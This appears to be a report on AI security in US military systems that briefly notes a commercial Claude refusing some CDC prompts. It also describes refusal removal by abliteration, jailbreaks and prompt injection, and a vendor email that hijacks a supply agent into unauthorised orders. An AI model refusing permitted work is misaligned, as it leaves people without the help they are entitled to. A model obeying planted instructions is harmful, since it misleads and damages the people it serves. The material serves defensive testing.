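FitzGerald and colleagues tried to remove refusals from EdgeRunner 20B, their company's own model, which had answered 3 percent of the veterans' questions. They used abliteration, which compares the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts, finds the direction in which the two differ on average, and edits the weights so that the model can no longer write along that direction. The edited model answered 69.5 percent of the questions, and its scores on other military tasks fell by an average of 2 percent. When they raised the answer rate to 93 percent, those scores fell by about 14 percent.

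They conclude that the department needs models trained for military use without the usual safety data, which is the kind of product EdgeRunner sells. Their measurements do show that removing refusals after training has a drawback. They also want to keep many safety behaviors, such as those against harassment or revealing personal information, and warn that capable military models themselves need strong protection.

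### Harms that authorization does not prevent

The case for testing jailbreaks rests on authorized users who misuse their access, people who steal access, and people who can cause harm without it. For each group, it helps to ask whether access control outside the model would prevent the same harm. With this kind of control, ordinary software checks a user's permissions before making a file or tool available to the model.

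#### Insiders and stolen accounts

Vetting reduces the number of disloyal users but does not eliminate them. Jack Teixeira, the Air National Guard airman who posted classified documents on the chat service Discord, had a Top Secret clearance. GenAI.mil has 1.7 million users, so even if only one account in 10,000 were compromised, there would be 170 compromised accounts.

An intruder with a stolen account may not need a jailbreak. A request to find and summarize every document about a planned move looks like normal staff work, so the model has no reason to refuse it. Access control would limit the intruder to documents the account's owner could open, but the model would make searching them much faster. A red team should test this by making ordinary requests from an account it treats as stolen and measuring how long the operators take to notice.

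#### Need-to-know limits written in a prompt

A jailbreak matters far more when the model has access to information that the user isn't allowed to see. ChatGPT Mil includes projects, files and custom GPTs, which are assistants that people set up with their own instructions and documents. An office could load a personnel file into a shared assistant and tell it to discuss only the parts that concern training. Any authorized user of that assistant could then use a successful jailbreak or direct prompt injection to get the rest of the file.

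As with retrieval poisoning, two things have to happen: the file has to enter the model's context, and the model then has to reveal it. Training and instructions make the model less likely to reveal the file, but a curious employee can keep trying. Access control can keep the file out of the context when the user lacks permission to read it, and then no prompt can extract it.

The department moved GAMECHANGER, its tool for searching policy documents, to GenAI.mil on June 26, 2026, partly so that all employees could use it. Most policies are meant to be read widely, so the move probably exposed little. Moving a collection of investigations or contract bids would require a permission check on every document.

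#### Classification by aggregation

Several unclassified facts can reveal a classified one when combined. A fuel order, a list of canceled leave and a port booking may each be harmless, but together they could reveal when a unit will deploy. Task Force Lima asked for research on this problem, and language models make it worse because combining documents is one of their strengths. How quickly nine people produced the exercise order on GenAI.mil gives some idea of how much material a small team can now bring together.

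Access control helps least here, since the user may have permission to read every document involved. Officials also could not review every combination in advance, because a collection of 1,000 documents contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three. They might instruct the model to refuse certain combinations, but they could not safely keep a list of those combinations on an unclassified network, because the list itself would point to the secrets.

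A jailbreak could defeat such an instruction, but it may be more common for an honest employee to ask for a useful summary and get one that should be classified. Better protections include smaller document collections, limits on how many files one request can draw on, and a trained person who reviews summaries before they circulate.

#### Outsiders who write the documents

Everyone who logs in to GenAI.mil is authorized, but its models also process text written by people who aren't. Gemini for Government uses retrieval-augmented generation and bases answers on Google searches, so a stranger can get text into the model by publishing a web page. Outsiders' text can also enter through contractors' proposals, emailed attachments and foreign news reports.

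This is indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001), and it undermines the claim that vetting users is enough. User permissions do not stop it, because the user is allowed to open the document. Controls on tools and outgoing data can stop some data theft, but not false answers like the one in the Copilot attack.

Many planted instructions work without a jailbreak, as in the flight search through ChatGPT's plugins. Testers should therefore start with plain injections and add a jailbreak only where the model refuses.

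### Jailbreak tests worth running

The useful tests are those in which the model's refusal protects something that no other control protects.

| Test | Worth running on GenAI.mil? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreaks that seek general knowledge, such as how a weapon works | Rarely | The answer is not a defense secret, and other sources offer it |
| Jailbreaks for lawful military requests | No | The department wants an answer, so the team should measure refusals instead |
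| Editing the model's weights from a user's account | No | Users cannot reach the weights; the team should check which administrators can |
| Extracting a restricted file from a shared assistant | Yes, if the file can enter the user's context | The refusal is then the only barrier |
| Combining documents into a fact that should be classified | Yes, with fictional documents | Permission to read each document does not prevent it |
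| A jailbreak inside a document or web page | Yes, after plain injections | The writer needs no account |
| Help with a cyberattack from a specialized model | Yes, if it can do more than public models | The help itself is then valuable to an adversary |

The team should check the retrieval records for the restricted file before trying any jailbreaks. If a synthetic file belonging to one office appears in the context of a user from another, the team has already found the fault, and it remains a fault even if jailbreaks rarely succeed.

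The aggregation test needs an ordinary request to compare jailbreaks against. Testers could write 30 fictional documents, three of which together reveal an invented deployment date, and first ask the model for a summary without using a jailbreak. If the summary reveals the date, a jailbreak adds nothing. If the model refuses because of an instruction, the testers can measure how often jailbreaks get past that instruction.

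A published attack success rate can mislead if the test includes requests that the department wants the model to answer. In a test of 200 jailbreaks, for example, 80 of 140 might succeed on lawful military questions and 20 of 60 on requests for another person's records. The overall rate would be 50 percent, but the rate for the records requests, which are the security concern, would be 33 percent. Before testing starts, the team needs to agree on a list of requests that the model should refuse.

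### Disagreements over what a model should refuse

Agreeing on that list is partly political, and in 2026 a dispute over who decides what the military may use AI for led to a lawsuit. The dispute does not show how well any model resists attack.

In fall 2025, the department and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the department told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to give up most of them but kept two, which barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

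Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. It also argued that the lawmakers who wrote existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it change suppliers. The department held that the law already sets limits and that a supplier should not add its own. Hegseth told the company that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He had already ordered that the department's AI contracts permit any lawful use.

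The limits in dispute were contract terms. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the department used its model. A user could break them without a jailbreak by giving Claude a forbidden task that it did not refuse. Refusals had caused trouble elsewhere in the government in 2025, when a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this.

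It is less clear what the department wants from another supplier, OpenAI. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that calls for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates." OpenAI says it rejected that language in a draft and that the signed contract lacks it. A government lawyer first told The Intercept that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the statement. A Pentagon spokesperson later said the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI. The document concerns models for national security problems and does not mention ChatGPT Mil.

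#### The court cases

On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes. One case went to the district court in California. The other is a petition to the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

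On August 27 the California court ruled mostly for Anthropic. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism and denied it due process, and that the designation exceeded the statute. The government had argued that it could no longer trust Anthropic to ensure the integrity of its models, but it conceded that the company's technology was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are opaque. The court added that the department remains free to choose its suppliers, so the ruling does not require it to put Claude on GenAI.mil.

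The appeals court in Washington may see the matter differently. In April it declined to suspend the other designation, and in May two of its three judges questioned whether a court could second-guess Hegseth's decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported at the end of August that the case was still open and that the government was expected to appeal the California ruling. After that ruling, Michael said Anthropic was still a designated supply chain risk for the department and its contractors, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

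## Thunderforge and other defense agents: tool permissions in planning and logistics

An agent can act by itself, unlike a chatbot on GenAI.mil, whose bad answers have no effect until someone acts on them. The harm from a successful attack on an agent therefore depends largely on which tools it can call and whose permissions it uses. The Defense Department has agents for planning and logistics and is acquiring more for network defense. It has described their purposes in some detail but published very little about their permissions and, it seems, no results from attacks on them.

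### Thunderforge

Thunderforge is a prototype system of agents that help military headquarters write and test plans. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) announced the contract on March 5, 2025. Scale AI leads the work, and Microsoft supplies language models. Scale AI's *Introducing Thunderforge* (2025) explains that the defense company Anduril is adding Scale's language model technology to Lattice, its modeling and simulation software. According to DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* (2025), Indo-Pacific Command and European Command would get the system first, and other commands would follow if it met expectations.

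Planners need to know where units are, how ready they are, how much traffic a bridge or port can handle, and how much ammunition is in stock. Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025) reports that officers spend hundreds of hours collecting such facts from incompatible computer systems. DIU asked for software that could summarize this material, draft plans and orders, and run wargames to compare courses of action.

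beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, an extract from an IEEE Spectrum article, gives more detail on the agents. Each acts as a digital staff officer. Several of them critique a plan from the viewpoint of different military domains and point out weaknesses that the human planners missed. The system will eventually query internal databases and run the department's own simulations. Breaking Defense adds that it will handle classified information at several levels.

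In these descriptions, the agents produce drafts, critiques and simulation results, but have no stated power to issue orders or move supplies. Scale AI promises they will work "always under human oversight." Dan Tadross, who leads the company's public sector business, said the design moves the operator from being "in the loop," managing one process closely, to "on the loop," judging the options the agents generate.

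An officer on the loop sees the combined result but may never see the document that influenced it. Suppose a planted sentence in a port survey makes one agent halve its estimate of a pier's capacity. The other agents plan around the wrong figure, and the finished plan looks consistent. Bryce Goodman, DIU's program lead, has acknowledged that language models can make such mistakes without an attacker, such as writing a convincing plan that sends a warship through Australia. An officer would be far more likely to notice that route than the wrong pier capacity.

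#### The project in late 2026

Indo-Pacific Command tested some of Thunderforge's functions in a tabletop exercise in June 2025. Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) had reported that the command would use Thunderforge in Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff face a simulated enemy. That enemy could also have attacked the planning agents, for instance by planting false reports, but Defense One mentions no plan for this.

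*Media Monitor* (2026) reports that agents from the project were in use at both commands by October 2026. It also reports that an unnamed "leading defense research organization" found that planning teams completed mission analysis 36 percent faster with the agents, and that their work was at least as good as that of control groups. The result appears in a promotion for a Scale AI eBook. On its sponsored page for the eBook, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, Scale AI describes the same percentage as a cut in planning time.

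Mission analysis is only one step in planning. If it takes a fifth of the total time, cutting it by 36 percent shortens the whole process by about 7 percent. The eBook also discusses adversarial manipulation as a risk, but the published result includes only speed and quality, with no attack success rate.

Cameron Stanley, the head of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), did not mention Thunderforge when he described the department's AI projects to a House subcommittee in May 2026, but this probably means little because DIU runs the project. *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026) lists other work on agents with the same two commands, including Agent Network, which CDAO describes as covering everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution." An agent that works along the whole kill chain, from finding a target to striking it, would need much more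 careful limits than one that critiques drafts.

### Agents that GenAI.mil users build

On March 10, 2026, the department added Agent Designer to GenAI.mil. This Google tool lets employees build agents without writing code. According to the Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer*, the agents can carry out multistep tasks and draw on various data sources, and their builders can share them with a team for immediate use. The document's examples include after-action reports and apps that analyze financial data.

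In less than five weeks, users built more than 103,000 agents and ran them in 1.1 million sessions, about 11 per agent, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026). In May, Stanley said that the platform had deployed over 60,000 agents, but Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a later page sponsored by Google, claims more than half a million. These counts may measure different things, since someone can build an agent and never use it.

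A red team could not test all of these agents separately. At one day each, 103,000 tests would take one person more than 400 working years. It would be better to test the platform to find out which tools it can give an agent, then inspect the agents that can change records or send messages. An agent that only writes memos can mislead its reader, but an attacker cannot use it to do much else.

Sharing an agent needs a separate test because it can expose a restricted file without a jailbreak. If the agent opens the file with its builder's permissions, everyone with access to the agent can ask it about the file.

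### Agents in logistics

Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo for the whole military, has given one of the fuller public accounts of AI in logistics. During Operation Epic Fury, the war with Iran that began in February 2026, the command put data scientists beside the operators in its operations center. *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) reports that they built about 33 apps in the first two weeks. Ryan Samuelson, the command's chief data and AI officer, wanted a first working version of each within 24 hours.

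One tool searched incoming State Department cables for anything that could affect transport, such as limits on the use of bases or airspace. The team then applied it to data on aircraft and cargo. Each morning the commander could ask what had happened in the past day and get a summary in about 15 seconds, including how many movements were late. Samuelson said preparing this summary used to take four or five people several hours.

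Both uses require the tool only to read and summarize, so a planted sentence could not reroute an aircraft, though it might hide an airspace closure from the commander. A 24-hour deadline leaves almost no time for an attack test. The apps' security therefore depends heavily on the access controls of the Maven Smart System, the data platform where the team deployed them.

Before a ship moves into position to launch a missile, planners have to check whether it has enough fuel, where it will refuel and reload, and whether the launcher works. In Defense One's *INDOPACOM was all in on Anthropic. Now it’s working to adjust* (2026), Bob Stephenson, Indo-Pacific Command's director of requirements and resources, said the command was trying to build agent workflows that handle these linked questions at scale. An attacker can make an agent that only reports fuel shortages give bad advice, and might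 get one that can also order fuel to send a tanker to the wrong port.

### Project Griffin

The Army's Project Griffin is a pilot for agents that defend its networks. *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (Lawrence, 2026) describes a solicitation for a capability called the Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node (IRON). IRON's agents would take in data from the Army's network sensors, separate real threats from false alarms, and respond through existing security software such as Microsoft Defender. The Army reasons that human analysts cannot keep up with the volume of sensor data or with attackers who use AI.

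Wayne Sok, a product manager for the Army's defensive cyber programs, asked companies for help using agents without widening the attack surface, the set of points where an attacker can try to get in. "If the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed," Sok said. Sok also mentioned an OpenAI model's attack on the company Hugging Face. Nobody had intended that attack, but Sok pointed out that an adversary would be trying to cause harm.

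The concern is reasonable because intruders can choose some of the text that reaches a network sensor, such as file names and email subject lines. They could use that text to tell an agent to ignore them, or to make it treat a healthy server as infected and disconnect it. The Army's own defenses would then shut down the service the intruders wanted to stop.

The solicitation includes several limits on what the agents can do:

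- Administrators set confidence thresholds that determine which responses the agents may make.
- A "master kill switch" stops pending autonomous actions at the higher response levels within seconds.
- An "undo" function reverses commands that the agents have triggered.
- An automatic audit trail records every action.

The undo function would help with the disconnected server but could not recover data stolen while an agent ignored an intruder. The thresholds help when an agent is uncertain, but much less against planted evidence, which may make an agent confident and wrong. An audit trail is most useful if it also stores the text the agent read before acting, because investigators can then trace a bad command to the message that caused it.

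According to Lawrence (2026) in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*, the Army had narrowed more than 100 submissions to two companies by October 12, 2026, and planned to name them that week. Army Cyber Command was already training other agents in a sandbox and then letting them work on the Army's part of the defense network under human supervision. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said the command treats each agent like a human operator with limited duties.

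### The three parts of excessive agency

OWASP's entry on excessive agency divides it into too much functionality, too many permissions and too much autonomy. A developer can fix one and leave the others in place.

| Part | Planning example | Supply example |
|---|---|---|
| Too many functions | An agent that compares routes can also edit the shared record of where units are | An agent that answers questions about stock can also change delivery addresses |
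| Too broad permissions | An agent that plans fuel for one region can read every command's war plans | An agent for a depot that never spends over $50,000 on an order can submit orders of up to $5 million |
| Too much autonomy | An agent sends a draft order to subordinate units as soon as a simulation ends | An agent submits an emergency order without anyone checking it |

For each tool, a reviewer can ask whether the task needs it, which records it should reach, and whether a person should approve its use. In Project Griffin, the ability to disconnect a computer is a function, the list of computers an agent may disconnect is a permission, and the confidence thresholds limit the agent's autonomy. Permission to disconnect every computer in the Army would be too broad even with a strict threshold.

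### How an agent lends out its permissions

Developers often give an agent its own account so that it can work for many people or run overnight. That account may have access that the people writing to the agent lack. In the supply case, the confused deputy problem works as follows:

1. A vendor, who cannot log in to the ordering system, sends an email with a hidden instruction to order 500 pumps.
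2. A clerk asks the agent to summarize the day's quotes, and the agent reads the email.
3. The agent follows the instruction and submits the order through its own account.
4. The ordering system checks that account, finds that it may place orders, and accepts.

The vendor has placed an order without stealing a password. The ordering system worked correctly, and its log shows a valid request from an approved account.

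Let A be the actions the agent's account allows, U the actions the user may take, and W the actions the writer of the text may take. An agent with its own credentials can do anything in A, whoever is directing it. If it is also limited to the user's permissions, it can take only the actions in both A and U, written A ∩ U. The attack then fails if the user is a clerk who may not place orders, but it succeeds if the user is a purchasing officer who may, because the order is in both sets.

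The NCSC's rule is that a model should have no more privileges than the party whose text it is reading, which limits the agent to A ∩ U ∩ W. A vendor may submit a quote but not order on the Army's behalf, so after reading a vendor's email the agent could only record the quote. This stops the attack for every user, but the software must track who wrote each piece of text in the context.

Tracking is harder in a system like Thunderforge, whose agents combine their analyses. If one agent reads a hostile document and passes a summary to another, the summary needs the same restrictions as the document. Classification must carry over in the same way, because an agent that reads a Secret file and helps write an unclassified annex can reveal Secret information even if no one attacks the system.

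### A supply agent under attack

A hypothetical supply agent reads vendors' email and has tools to query stock, draft orders, submit orders and change delivery addresses. If an attacker sends it 50 hostile messages a month and each has a 2 percent chance of hijacking it, the expected number of hijacks is 50 × 0.02, or one a month. This average holds even if the attempts are not independent, unlike the usual calculation of the chance of at least one hijack.

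Now suppose that a person has to approve every order before the agent submits it. If each hijack produces one bad draft, then

bad orders per month = n × h × (1 − c),

where n is the number of hostile messages, h is the hijack rate and c is the share of bad drafts that reviewers catch. With c at 90 percent, the result is 0.1 bad orders a month, or one every ten months.

The reviewers' 90 percent matters as much as the model's 2 percent, but it is much less likely to stay constant. An honest agent might produce 600 drafts a month, one of them bad. After hundreds of correct drafts in a row, people tend to approve by habit, a problem known as approval fatigue.

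| Bad drafts caught | Bad orders per month | Average time between bad orders |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01 | More than 8 years |
| 90% | 0.1 | 10 months |
| 70% | 0.3 | Just over 3 months |
| 50% | 0.5 | 2 months |
| 20% | 0.8 | About 5 weeks |

If fatigue lowers the share of bad orders a reviewer catches from 90 to 50 percent, five times as many get through. The decline may go unnoticed, because a reviewer who approves everything is still right 599 times out of 600.

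Approval also protects only the tools it covers. A hijacked agent could change a delivery address instead of the orders, sending a genuine, approved shipment to a warehouse the attacker uses. If half of the hijacks do this and address changes need no approval, the expected number of harmful actions is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.55 a month. Even perfect reviewers could reduce it only to 0.5.

The tool for querying stock gives the agent sensitive information, because stock levels can reveal how ready a unit is to fight. The agent in this example cannot send email, but its orders go to a vendor, and a hijacked agent could put the stock figures in an order's delivery notes. Reviewers should therefore read the free text in an order as well as the item and price.

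#### Measuring the reviewers

The owner should measure the catch rate, because 90 percent is only an assumption. A red team can add fictional bad drafts to the normal queue and block them from reaching a vendor. If reviewers catch 45 of 50, the true rate could plausibly be from about 78 to 97 percent, which means 0.03 to 0.22 bad orders a month. The team should spread the drafts over several weeks and include busy days, since reviewers will probably do better than usual if they know they are being tested.

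As in the Copilot attack, the reviewers also need a source that the attacker does not control. For example, if a draft changes a vendor's address and cites the vendor's email as evidence, the reviewers should check the address against the contract.

### What each remedy costs

MITRE recommended several limits of this kind after its OpenClaw investigation, and the supply example gives a rough idea of how much staff time they would take. Suppose a person needs 5 minutes to review an order or an address change, and 6 minutes to change an address by hand. The agent handles 600 orders and 10 address changes a month, and 150 of the orders follow from a vendor's email. Half of the hijacks target orders and half target addresses.

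| Remedy | Harmful actions per month | Staff time per month | Loss of usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | None | None |
| Remove the address tool | 0.5, or 1 if attackers switch to orders | 1 hour | The agent can't redirect a delivery when a unit moves |
| Use the permissions of a buyer who can order but not change addresses | 0.5, or 1 if attackers switch to orders | Little | Work that needs someone else's access has to wait |
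| No submission or address change after reading vendor email | 0.1, if people submit the drafts and catch 90% of bad ones | 12.5 hours | The agent can't replace a canceled shipment by itself |
| Approval of every order and address change | 0.1, if reviewers catch 90% | About 51 hours | Every order waits for a reviewer |

Removing a tool that the task rarely needs disrupts little work, and it is reliable because no wording in an email can make the agent use a tool it doesn't have. A team could also remove the submission tool, but someone would then have to enter all 600 orders, which may take longer than approving them.

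Using the buyer's permissions causes few problems during the working day, but an agent that runs overnight has no user whose permissions it can borrow. An organization might let a buyer delegate limited authority until morning, for instance to reorder listed parts worth up to $5,000. Without such a limit, the delegated account has the same problem as the agent's own account.

Blocking consequential actions after the agent has read untrusted text gives the same estimate as universal approval but takes about a quarter of the staff time, because people review only the drafts that an outsider could have influenced. They may also pay closer attention to 150 risky drafts than to 600 mostly ordinary ones. But the software has to label the risky drafts, because if they go into a common queue unlabeled, the agent could submit one in a later session in which it has not read any email.

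This rule also prevents the agent from doing some of its most useful work. When a vendor writes that a part will be three weeks late, the owner would like the agent to find another supplier and order from it. As a compromise, a separate model can read the email and fill in a form with fixed fields for the part number, quantity and delivery date. Ordinary software then checks the form against the contract, and the ordering agent never receives the email. The vendor can still lie about the date, but the form has no field for instructions.

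The remedies work better together. If 120 of the 150 email-related orders are repeats, with a known vendor, a known address and the usual quantity, software could approve those and send only the other 30 to a person, who would spend 2.5 hours a month reviewing them. An attacker could still trigger an unnecessary order for ordinary parts, but it would go to the right warehouse, and the depot could probably return the parts or use them later.

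### The argument for speed in wartime

Supporters of military agents argue that limits like these defeat the purpose of using them. An enemy who skips these checks may act first. Tadross and a colleague complained in a report covered by The Washington Times (2026) that operational plans take two years to write and are often out of date before anyone prints them. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* contends that today's military staffs are too slow for a war in which agents act in milliseconds. An article from Harvard's Belfer Center suggests that once a commander has chosen a course of action, agents could help publish the orders that follow, saving hundreds of staff hours in each planning cycle.

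Tadross works for the company that leads Thunderforge, so he has an interest in this argument, but it is persuasive in some settings. An intrusion can spread through a network before an analyst opens the alert, and a defense that waits for approval may fail every time. Stephenson made a similar distinction for weapons, saying that Indo-Pacific Command's commander requires human agency for offensive weapons but allows automatic systems much more latitude under fire.

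The argument is weaker for planning and supply. The published time savings, at Transportation Command and in the test of mission analysis, come from reading, comparing and writing, which an agent can do without permission to submit or send anything. If an agent saves a team four hours of analysis and a person takes five minutes to approve the result, the team keeps nearly all of the savings. But if a plan generates 200 separate orders, one reviewer needs almost 17 hours to approve them at five minutes each.

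Smaller staffs would make this worse. In an experiment at the Army's Command and General Staff College, *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) compared 14 students working without AI with two students who had a set of planning agents. A headquarters that shrinks its staff this much loses most of the people who could check the agents' work.

War also increases the threat. Suppose an adversary raises the number of hostile messages to the supply agent from 50 to 500 a month, and reviewers, tired and with more orders to check, catch only 60 percent of bad drafts. The agent then places 500 × 0.02 × 0.4, or 4, bad orders a month, 40 times as many as before. If the command drops approval to save time, it can expect 10 bad orders a month. Even an article in favor of military agents, published by American University (2025), calls for added cybersecurity and stress tests so that a staff relying on agents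 can withstand an attack.

It makes more sense to vary the limits by how much damage an action can do and how easily someone can reverse it. An agent could submit routine orders immediately and hold unusual ones for an hour so that anyone on the staff could cancel them. A network agent could isolate one laptop without asking but need approval to disconnect a headquarters. Commanders could also set looser wartime limits in advance, such as a higher maximum value for automatic orders. The one-click attack on OpenClaw worked by turning off user approval, so the agent must not be able to change these settings.

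Eubank said that Army Cyber Command already gives its agents more freedom as they learn, and that none has "strayed to this point." That is encouraging about normal operations, but it does not show how the agents would respond to an adversary who plants instructions in the data they read. Before the command removes a limit, a red team should attack the agents in the sandbox with that limit switched off.
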